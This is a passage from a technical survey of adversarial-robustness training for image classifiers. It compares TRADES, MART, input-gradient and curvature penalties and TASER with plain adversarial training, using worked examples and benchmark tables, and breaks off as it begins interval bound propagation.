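| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about four. Going from 1 to 5 added another six points of robust accuracy but reduced clean accuracy by more than five. On MNIST, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point. The larger CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-34-10, had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6.

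### An exact link to adversarial training

The TRADES loss and the adversarial training loss differ by one term and one weight. Let z and z′ be the logits for the clean and the attacked input, p and p′ the corresponding output probabilities, and y the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Write A(z) for log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)). The logarithm of each probability is then z_k − A(z), so the clean cross-entropy is A(z) − y·z, and the attack raises the cross-entropy by

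A(z′) − A(z) − y·(z′ − z)

The definition of the KL divergence gives a nearly identical expression, with p in place of y:

KL(p ‖ p′) = A(z′) − A(z) − p·(z′ − z)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p − y)·(z′ − z), and therefore

attacked CE = clean CE + (p − y)·(z′ − z) + KL(p ‖ p′)

This holds exactly, for any network with a softmax output and for any pair of inputs.

In the linear example, the two classes can have logits (0.9, 0) on the clean input and (0.55, 0) on the attacked one. The clean prediction is (0.711, 0.289) and the label is (1, 0), so p − y is (−0.289, 0.289). The logits change by (−0.35, 0), so the middle term is 0.289 × 0.35 = 0.101. The sum is 0.341 + 0.101 + 0.013 = 0.455.

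Adversarial training minimises all three terms with equal weight. TRADES keeps the first, multiplies the last by β, and drops the middle one, which is the only part of the increase in loss that involves the label. The vector p − y is the gradient of the clean cross-entropy with respect to the logits, so the middle term is the first-order effect of the attack on the loss, which penalties on the input gradient target. The last term, the KL divergence, is second-order, so it shrinks faster as the attack budget decreases. When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the middle term halves to 0.051, while the KL divergence falls by about three quarters to 0.003.

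At β = 1, TRADES would penalise only 0.013 of the 0.114 by which the attack raises the loss in this example. The two losses would be equal at a β of about 8.7, which may help explain why values around 6 work well. But if the clean prediction puts all its probability on the correct class, p equals y, the middle term vanishes, and the two losses are equal at β = 1.

### Two gradients in one penalty

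The KL penalty depends on the weights twice, through the clean prediction and through the attacked one. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that its gradient is identical to that of a sum of two familiar losses:

- A weighted squared error, ¼ Σ p_j·p_k·((z_j − z_k) − (z′_j − z′_k))², summed over all pairs of classes j and k. It compares the gaps between logits before and after the attack, and its gradient reaches only the clean logits.
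- A cross-entropy on the attacked input, with the clean prediction p as a fixed soft label. Its gradient reaches only the attacked logits.

Working out both parts for the linear example shows that they pull in different directions. With respect to the weights, the part that acts through the clean prediction is

0.072 × (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) = (0.029, 0.014, 0.043)

and the part that acts through the attacked prediction is

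−0.077 × (0.3, 0.3, 0.5) = (−0.023, −0.023, −0.038)

The gradients of the penalty's two parts sum to (0.006, −0.009, 0.005). A step against this gradient shrinks all three weights towards zero, which makes the classifier less sensitive. The clean cross-entropy has the gradient (−0.116, −0.058, −0.173), which points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the penalty's first part. The first part therefore opposes the classification loss by making the clean prediction less confident, while the second makes the attacked prediction more like the clean one. With β = 6 and learning rate 1, the full TRADES update gives the weights (2.081, −0.890, 0.645). To three decimal places, the second weight moves as far as in adversarial training, but the other two grow less.

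Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, measured this kind of conflict in deep networks. Their penalty acts on the network's internal representations instead of its output probabilities, and the rest of the loss is cross-entropy on both the clean and the attacked image. During training, the penalty's gradient opposed the classification loss's gradient in more than 40% of the network's parameters. Nearly all of this conflict came from pulling the clean representation towards the attacked one. It largely disappeared when they treated the clean representation as a constant (a "stop-gradient"), so that the penalty moved only the attacked one.

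Removing the conflict did not reliably make the networks better. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack, were:

| Change to the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| Separate batch normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

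Batch normalisation rescales the activations in each layer using their average and spread. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, so normalisation layers shared between them fit neither well. Waseda and colleagues gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers during training, which raised robust accuracy in all four combinations of network and dataset they tried. The stop-gradient alone improved both clean and robust accuracy in only two of the four. Mixing the statistics therefore seems to have done more damage than gradient conflict. They also report that TRADES has both problems, and that a stop-gradient version of it does better.

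Their measurements also show why invariance alone is not enough. A network that gives every image the same output has a KL penalty of zero. With the unmodified penalty, the clean and attacked representations had a cosine similarity of 0.9985 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.9693 for TRADES and 0.9423 for plain adversarial training. But the classes were less distinct in the unmodified network than in the repaired one.

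### Images the network already gets wrong

The boundary error counts only images that the network classifies correctly, but the TRADES penalty applies to every image. In a two-class logistic classifier, the KL divergence is always largest when the attack moves the score towards zero. If the correct label in the linear example were −1, the classifier would be wrong about the clean input. The attack in PGD training would raise the score from 0.9 to 1.25, further from the right answer. The TRADES attack would still produce (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), which lowers the score towards the right answer, and the penalty would train the classifier to resist that change.

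*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduces MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), a method based on misclassified images. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind it. A network trained with ten-step PGD got 13% of the training images wrong. Leaving those images unattacked during a new round of adversarial training drastically lowered the final robustness, while leaving the same number of correctly classified images unattacked lowered it only slightly.

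The MART loss is

BCE(f(x′), y) + β · (1 − p_y) · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where p_y is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds −log(1 − q) to the usual cross-entropy, with q the probability of the strongest wrong class on the attacked image. The attack itself maximises ordinary cross-entropy, as in PGD training. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the original value of β as 6.

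MART brings back the label-dependent term that TRADES drops. The attacked cross-entropy already contains the KL divergence once, so the total weight on the divergence is 1 + β(1 − p_y), ignoring the boost. In the linear example, this weight is 2.7 with the correct label +1, and would be 5.3 if the correct label were −1. MART still penalises any change in the prediction for a misclassified image, and does so more heavily than for a correctly classified one, but the cross-entropy term now pushes the prediction towards the correct label.

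Other methods give more weight to images near the decision boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) found that adding such weights to MART's KL term made little difference, though weighting the loss on attacked images appeared to help. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, the geometry-aware method keeps 37.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.89% for PGD training with averaged model weights on the same architecture, according to figures collected in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

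An experiment in the same paper suggests why borderline images may deserve less attention. Wang, Ye and colleagues picked out the correctly classified training images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make the network misclassify. Cutting the perturbations on these images to that tenth, or to zero, hardly changed the network's robustness, whereas the same cut on the remaining images greatly reduced it. The experiment used misclassified images only in clean form, so it does not contradict the finding behind MART.

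Cui and colleagues changed the KL penalty to handle wrong predictions. Their squared-error term weights each pair of classes by p_j·p_k, computed from the network's prediction for that one image, so a wrong prediction puts more weight on the wrong class. In these weights, they replaced the image's own prediction with the average prediction over all training images with the same label. They also let the gradient of the squared error reach the attacked logits, which it doesn't in the ordinary KL divergence.

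On CIFAR-100, the baseline, TRADES combined with a method that also perturbs the weights during training, had 62.87% clean accuracy and 30.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. Changing only the gradient made little difference, giving 62.69% and 30.42%. Adding the class averages raised the figures to 65.76% and 31.91%. The gain shrinks when data are plentiful. With 50 million generated images, the new loss reached 39.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 38.83% for the earlier record on the same architecture. With 20 million on CIFAR-10, it reached 67.75%, compared with 67.31% for the earlier record.

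### Measured against plain adversarial training

Rice and colleagues found that early-stopped PGD training slightly outperformed TRADES, but their comparison changed more than the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* examined both sets of code and found that they also differed in the penalty on the size of the weights (2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for PGD training), the starting point of the attack, and how batch normalisation worked during the attack.

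Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) held the settings fixed in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each loss, stopped training early in every case, and tested the networks with a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. They also swapped the inner attacks, using the KL attack for adversarial training and the cross-entropy attack for TRADES. The last two columns show the results with 500,000 extra images.

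| Loss | Attack in training | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Same, budget 9.6/255 | cross-entropy | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| Adversarial training | KL | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
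| MART | cross-entropy | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES gained about one point of robust accuracy over adversarial training, both with and without extra images. Ten repeated runs of the baseline varied by only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain comes from the penalty rather than the label-free attack, since without extra images TRADES did even better with the cross-entropy attack. MART gained as much as TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone but nothing with extra data. Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to cause mild gradient masking. In their worst case, a much larger network kept 71.08% accuracy under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

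A one-point gain is real but easy to match. Without extra images, raising the training budget of plain adversarial training by a fifth gave 51.81%, nearly the TRADES figure, and slightly better clean accuracy. Averaging the weights over training, without changing the loss, added 1.41 points. With extra images, the larger budget closed only about a third of the gap, and Gowal and colleagues used TRADES for their record-setting networks.

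The 2026 comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues covers harder datasets. They averaged three runs for each method and used the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 79.67% / 47.62% | 77.93% / 46.70% |
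| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 82.78% / 50.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 49.83% / 25.00% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.51% / 27.71% | 56.84% / 27.97% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.75% / 16.60% | 39.70% / 17.18% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 51.14% / 20.02% | 45.57% / 21.07% |

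On CIFAR-10, TRADES is again ahead by 0.9 points with both networks. On the other two datasets, its margin is between −0.5 and +0.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 between runs, so the advantage does not carry over. Under ten-step PGD, MART beats PGD training in all six rows, by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Under AutoAttack, four of those gains shrink to about 0.1 points or less, and only the wider networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet still show a clear gain. MART also lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 7 points.

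Papers that report larger margins often use a weak baseline. Waseda and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies of 42.42% for adversarial training and 48.54% for TRADES, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their TRADES figure is within a point of the one in the table above, but their adversarial training figure is more than four points lower than the table's. Robust overfitting could explain a gap that large.

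Newer penalties compare different pairs of predictions. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping or flipping, attacks both, and penalises the difference between the two attacked predictions. In tests by Wang, Ye and colleagues, this improved on PGD training in both clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy in five of the six settings. Their own method blends the two attacked copies and compares the prediction for the blend with a blend of the clean predictions. It also uses weaker attacks on borderline images. It beat PGD training under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 1.3 points in all six settings, with almost no loss of clean accuracy in any of them.

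## Penalising input gradients and curvature

Gradient penalties are meant to replace the attacks that TRADES and MART run on every training image. A single backward pass gives the input gradient, so training can penalise the gradient's size instead of perturbing the image. Whether this works depends on how well the gradient at the original image describes changes in the loss across the whole perturbation budget.

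### The first-order link

Write ℓ(x) for the loss on input x with its correct label. For a small perturbation δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the FGSM step maximises the last term. Each input value then adds ε times its absolute derivative, so

max ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the Euclidean length takes the place of the absolute sum. The general rule uses the dual norm, which is the largest inner product a vector can have with any perturbation of size 1. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Adding ε times the dual norm of the gradient to the ordinary loss therefore approximates adversarial training, with no attack.

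In the linear example, the absolute derivatives sum to 1.012. At ε = 0.1 the formula predicts an attacked loss of 0.341 + 0.101 = 0.442, and the true value is 0.455. At ε = 0.3 it predicts 0.645, but the true value is 0.771. The second error matters more because a loss of 0.645 is below log 2 (0.693), which would mean that the predicted label stays the same, but the attack actually changes it. Tripling ε makes the error almost ten times larger, as expected for a second-order effect.

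The identity that links TRADES to adversarial training also shows what the approximation leaves out. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs, and let r = z′ − z − Jδ be the part of the change in the logits that J fails to predict. Then

attacked CE = clean CE + δ·∇ℓ(x) + (p − y)·r + KL(p ‖ p′)

This equation is exact, but a gradient penalty keeps only its first two terms. In a linear classifier r is zero, so the first-order formula's only error is the KL divergence, which is 0.013 at ε = 0.1. In a deep network the logits also change nonlinearly between the clean and the attacked input, and a gradient penalty does not directly limit this nonlinearity.

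### What is exact for linear models

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study models that predict a number y as x·β, with the squared error as the loss. An attacker can shift the prediction by at most ε times the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖\*, and will shift it away from the target. The worst-case loss is therefore exactly

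(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖\*)²

and no search remains. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error plus 2ε·|y − x·β|·‖β‖\* plus ε²‖β‖\*².

For ℓ∞ attacks, ‖β‖\* is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lasso, a standard regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, penalises the same sum. It multiplies the sum by a constant, whereas adversarial training also multiplies it by the error on each example. Even so, when Ribeiro and colleagues varied the attack budget and the lasso's penalty on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable sets of coefficients. Training against ℓ2 attacks similarly resembles ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, except that a large enough budget drives every coefficient to zero.

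When a model has more coefficients than training examples, many choices of β fit the data perfectly. Every attack budget below a certain threshold then leads to the same solution, the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm.

For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues generalise a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), who showed that certain robust support vector machines are equivalent to ordinary ones. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose loss, max(0, 1 − y·w·x), is zero once the margin is at least 1. If the attacker may perturb each example by ε, the loss becomes max(0, 1 − y·w·x + ε‖w‖\*). As in the logistic case, the norm of the weights is inside the loss, so it has little or no effect on examples with a large margin. In the linear example, the attack adds 0.114 to the loss at a margin of 0.9, but with the same weights it would add only 0.003 at a margin of 5.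 An ordinary penalty on the weights would keep shrinking them regardless of the margin.

### Why a small gradient is not enough

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, turned the first-order formula into a sufficient condition for robustness. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its first-order estimate within the budget, and let ℓ₀ be a level below which the prediction is always correct (log 2 for cross-entropy). No attack within the budget can change the label if

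ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + ω(ε) < ℓ₀

So the clean loss, the gradient and the approximation error all have to be small. Gradient penalties act directly only on the gradient, and rescaling the weights in the linear example shows that a smaller gradient need not make the classifier more robust. Multiplying all the weights by 0.01 cuts the gradient norm from 1.012 to 0.017, but raises the clean loss to 0.689, just under log 2. Multiplying them by 10 also shrinks the gradient norm, to 0.004, as in the earlier example of gradient masking, but the approximation error grows because the loss is nearly flat at the input and bends sharply upwards near the decision boundary. In both cases the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the label is still 0.257. The cross-entropy term discourages scaling the weights down but encourages scaling them up.

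A gradient penalty can also miss a steep rise in the loss close to an image. Many deep networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so the slope of the network changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on. Suppose that the loss is 0.1 at an image, stays flat until a pixel has changed by 0.01, and then rises by 50 per unit of change. The gradient at the image is zero, and so is the penalty, but at a distance of 8/255 the loss has reached 1.17, which is high enough for a wrong label. Neither term of the training loss corrects this. Finlay and Oberman warn that ReLU networks can behave this way, and that PGD may then miss the harmful perturbations as well.

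### Double backpropagation and finite differences

Drucker and Le Cun introduced gradient penalties in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. Their method, double backpropagation, runs a backward pass to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. It then adds the squared length of that gradient to the loss and runs a second backward pass through the first to compute how each weight affects the total.

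Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the penalty λ‖∇ℓ‖₂² as a defence by training small networks with it on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (images of letters). The networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, and at large budgets they generally did so better than networks trained on FGSM examples. However, they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, as Ross and Doshi-Velez remark. Combining the penalty with FGSM training gave the best white-box results on SVHN, which suggests that each method gives some protection that the other does not.

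The first-order formula contains the plain norm, whereas most of these penalties square it. Finlay and Oberman derive the square from an attacker who has no fixed budget but whose gain from a perturbation v is reduced by ‖v‖²/(2c). If the gradient has dual norm g, the gain before this reduction is g‖v‖, so the best perturbation has size cg and the net gain is cg²/2. They prefer this attacker because a hard budget excludes harmful perturbations that are only slightly too large.

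They also replaced the second backward pass through the first with a finite difference:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

Here d is the gradient scaled to length 1 and h is a small step, 0.01 in Finlay and Oberman's experiments. Training treats d as fixed and needs only ordinary backpropagation. For ℓ∞ attacks, d is the sign of the gradient divided by the square root of the number of inputs, so x + hd is a very short FGSM step. On a CIFAR-10 image it moves each pixel value by about 0.00018, less than a hundredth of the usual budget. The finite difference also captures some of the curvature over that step, which Finlay and Oberman count as an advantage, but the step covers very little of the neighbourhood.

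Their results follow the pattern the theory predicts. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with four methods and used the most successful attack on each image. At 2/255, a network trained with the stronger of two ℓ1 penalties kept 81.5% accuracy, close to the 83.2% of a network trained on seven-step PGD at that budget. At 8/255 it kept 41.3%, while a network trained on PGD at 8/255 kept 54.0%. The penalty reduced clean accuracy less (to 91.0%, compared with 83.7%). On ImageNet, a network trained with an ℓ2 penalty had a top-five accuracy of 47.2% at 2/255 but only 4.1% at 8/255. AutoAttack did not yet exist, so these figures may be too high.

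A Jacobian penalty applies to the derivatives of the logits instead of the loss, and is usually the sum of the squares of all the entries in J. It needs no labels. It also closes one of the loopholes above, because multiplying the weights by 10 makes this penalty a hundred times larger. *TASER* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) uses it as a baseline for ordinary image corruptions such as noise and blur. It raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 73.4% to 81.4% and also improved accuracy on clean images, but random corruption is a much weaker test than an attack.

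### Penalising curvature and departures from linearity

If the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss around it, a penalty can act on how the gradient changes. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) introduced CURE, which takes one step of fixed length along the FGSM direction and penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the two ends of the step. In the linear example, the gradient is 27% longer at the attacked input than at the clean one. CURE needs one more gradient evaluation but no search for an adversarial example.

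The local linearity regulariser, LLR, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), looks for the worst point in the budget. It computes

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

over all allowed δ, and penalises both γ and the size of δ·∇ℓ(x) at the perturbation it finds. The search uses gradient steps much like PGD, so LLR still has an inner attack, aimed at the linear approximation instead of the label. In the linear example γ equals the KL divergence from the clean to the attacked prediction, so LLR would penalise every part of the attacked loss there, with one weight for the first-order term and another for the remainder.

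*Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (2023) samples two random points within the perturbation budget instead of searching for them. It takes a weighted average of the points and compares the loss there with the same weighted average of their two losses. The difference is zero wherever the loss is linear.

A further method, Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (2020), trains the Jacobian to look like a natural image. The word "adversarially" refers to a second network that tries to tell Jacobians from real images, so the basic method does not attack the inputs. RobustBench lists three of these methods for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

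| Method | Inner search | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | yes | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| CURE | no | ResNet-18 | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | no | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |

LLR comes within a quarter of a point of TRADES, which also searches the whole budget. CURE is about eight points behind the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the comparison by Wang, Ye and colleagues, although that network benefited from a later training recipe. Networks trained with the third method are about as fragile as ordinary ones. Since the three entries differ in architecture and training, the table does not prove that the search accounts for the difference in robustness, but up to this point no method without such a search had come close to adversarial training under AutoAttack.

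### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer with a very simple penalty. They used Swin-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), and trained it on ImageNet with the loss

0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. If both weights were 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the attacked loss. The chosen weights make the gradient count half as much again relative to the cross-entropy.

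For comparison, they trained the same network on three-step PGD examples, with a recipe that held the ImageNet record at the time. Both runs started from the same kind of pretrained network and lasted 100 epochs. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
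| PGD, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly better clean accuracy and less computing time. The gap in robust accuracy widens from 0.4 points at the smallest perturbation budget to 4.5 at the largest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training with a smaller budget might do better at 1/255 and 2/255, so the small gaps there may understate its advantage. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and training for another 30 epochs increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

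Given the record of small-gradient methods, gradient masking is the obvious worry. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried several checks:

- Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks broke only another 0.02% of images, and adding two further attacks broke 0.08%.
- Adversarial examples made for the PGD-trained network left 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% for 100-step PGD run directly on the penalised network. If masking had blocked the direct attack, the transferred examples should have worked better.
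- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

These checks make masking unlikely, but the team that proposed the defence ran all of them. An attack designed by outside researchers specifically against this defence would be stronger evidence.

The CIFAR-10 result in the same paper looks similar but is less convincing. At 8/255, a small residual network kept 39.60% accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with PGD training. That PGD baseline is weak, with clean accuracy of only 69.81%. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Wang, Ye and colleagues has 13 points more clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is seven points higher than the penalty's.

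### Smooth activations

Why did a penalty that had disappointed for years suddenly work? Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute it mainly to the activation function. Transformers typically use GELU, which has a similar shape to ReLU but curves gently through zero. To isolate its effect, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU (another smooth function), and fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover its accuracy. They then trained each for 50 epochs with either method. These are the results on ImageNet at 4/255:

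| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD: clean | PGD: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with PGD training. The difference comes from the penalty's second backward pass, which computes how the gradient responds to a small change in the weights. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. The second pass doesn't capture these jumps, so a step meant to shrink the gradient may enlarge it.

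Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks gained some robustness on CIFAR-10, with a finite difference and a different penalty strength. The ResNet-50 experiment shows that a ReLU network could not be trained well with a penalty strong enough to rival adversarial training. Even with smooth activations, training needed both an adaptive optimiser such as Adam (which scales the step for each weight separately) and a very low initial learning rate to avoid collapse. Earlier attempts may have failed partly for that reason.

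### Away from the data point

The penalty leaves some of the network's behaviour uncontrolled, and this shows in tests at larger budgets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran 100-step PGD on the two Swin-B networks at budgets up to 32/255. The PGD-trained network's lead grew with the budget but stayed below ten points.

They also measured the loss along the straight line from each of 1,000 clean images to an attacked version. The penalised network had the lower loss very close to the image, but the PGD-trained network had the lower loss further along the line. The two networks had similar gradients at the clean images, but the penalised network's gradient grew faster along the line, and its curvature rose sharply just off the image. So smooth activations reduce the problem of the unprotected neighbourhood without removing it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network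 may overfit to the clean images by learning to have small gradients at those points in particular.

Applying the penalty at other points in the neighbourhood tests this idea. When they fine-tuned the penalised network for ten epochs with Gaussian noise added to the images, robust accuracy rose only from 51.66% (from a repeated evaluation of the main network) to 52.04%. Applying the penalty at attacked images gave 56.49%, slightly above PGD training alone. But that run started from the PGD-trained network and lasted one epoch, so most of its robustness came from PGD training. Random points seem to be poor substitutes for the worst ones, consistent with the failure of the random-noise penalty that Zhang and colleagues tested against TRADES.

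To first order, FGSM training and the ℓ1 gradient penalty minimise the same quantity, but only FGSM training collapsed partway through in experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. Their Swin-B, trained on FGSM examples from random starting points, had 52% accuracy under FGSM at epoch 57 but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. A likely reason is that FGSM training only requires a low loss at the end of one long step, which a network can achieve if the loss curves along the way, whereas the penalty applies to the slope at the start, which such curvature does not reduce.

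### Aligning gradients with edges

Large input gradients tend to lie along the edges of objects in robust networks and on flat regions in ordinary ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked whether this pattern is a by-product of robustness or can produce it. They computed an edge map for each image by summing the squares of its horizontal and vertical derivatives, then trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a class logit with that map. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. They drew the class at random, favouring classes to which the network assigned higher probability.

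The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was about 60% of what PGD training achieved, although the penalty uses no attack and does not explicitly limit the gradient's size. Earlier work had found much smaller gains in robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2023) aligned gradients with images typical of each class, which helped on small datasets but only slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

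Two variants of the experiment failed. Aligning the gradient of the loss instead of a logit made no progress even after 27 epochs. Aligning the absolute value of the logit gradient produced gradients with the right outline, but the network was not robust, because the sign of its gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the successful variant as significant evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness, but the absolute-value variant suggests that visual resemblance alone is not enough. An edge map has no negative values, so matching it with signs included also forces neighbouring derivatives to have the same sign, and that smoothness may explain much of the gain. The near-zero score of Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, which also aimed for image-like derivatives, is consistent with this reading.

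### Penalties that depend on the data distribution

The penalties so far treat every direction in the input space alike. TASER, the method of Kozyra and Reinert, takes into account which inputs are likely to occur. Let f be a single number computed from the network's output, such as the margin between the correct class and the others, and let s(x) be the direction in which inputs become more probable fastest (the gradient of the log-density, which a diffusion model can estimate). The penalty is the average of

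(Δf(x) + s(x)·∇f(x))²

where Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f, measures curvature. The second part measures how strongly f responds when an input moves towards or away from the typical data. Like CURE, TASER has no inner search.

In a synthetic test with data near a sphere in 80 dimensions, a version of the penalty without the curvature term had the intended effect. It cut the average sensitivity to moves off the sphere from 0.827 to 0.055, while sensitivity to moves along it hardly changed (6.12 before and 6.22 after).

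Kozyra and Reinert designed the method mainly for changes in the data such as noise or a different measuring instrument, and treat attacks as a side question. Used on its own with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, TASER raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 10.6%. Their other tests add it to adversarial training, and the outcome then depends on how they augment the training images. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

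| Augmentation | TRADES | TRADES with TASER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% / 22.0% | 65.9% / 29.4% |
| Flips | 72.3% / 28.7% | 65.4% / 30.0% |
| Flips and crops | 74.1% / 34.4% | 61.9% / 25.7% |

TASER does serious harm when training uses flips and crops, as nearly all competitive recipes for CIFAR-10 do. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the diffusion model's estimates don't fit the altered images, but they have not separated this from other causes. Reduced overfitting may also explain part of the gain without augmentation. In a separate set of runs, adding TASER to TRADES raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Perturbing the network's weights during training, without TASER, raised it from 18.9% to 27.3%, and adding TASER to that gained only 2.6 points more. The best result with TASER and no augmentation, 31.2%, is still below TRADES with flips and crops.

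## Training against provable bounds

Neither attacks nor gradient penalties cover every perturbation within the budget. Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that does. This calculation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. If the upper bound is below log 2, no attack within the budget can succeed.

### Interval bound propagation by hand

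Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and bias b lie in intervals with centres μ and radii r, the outputs lie in intervals with

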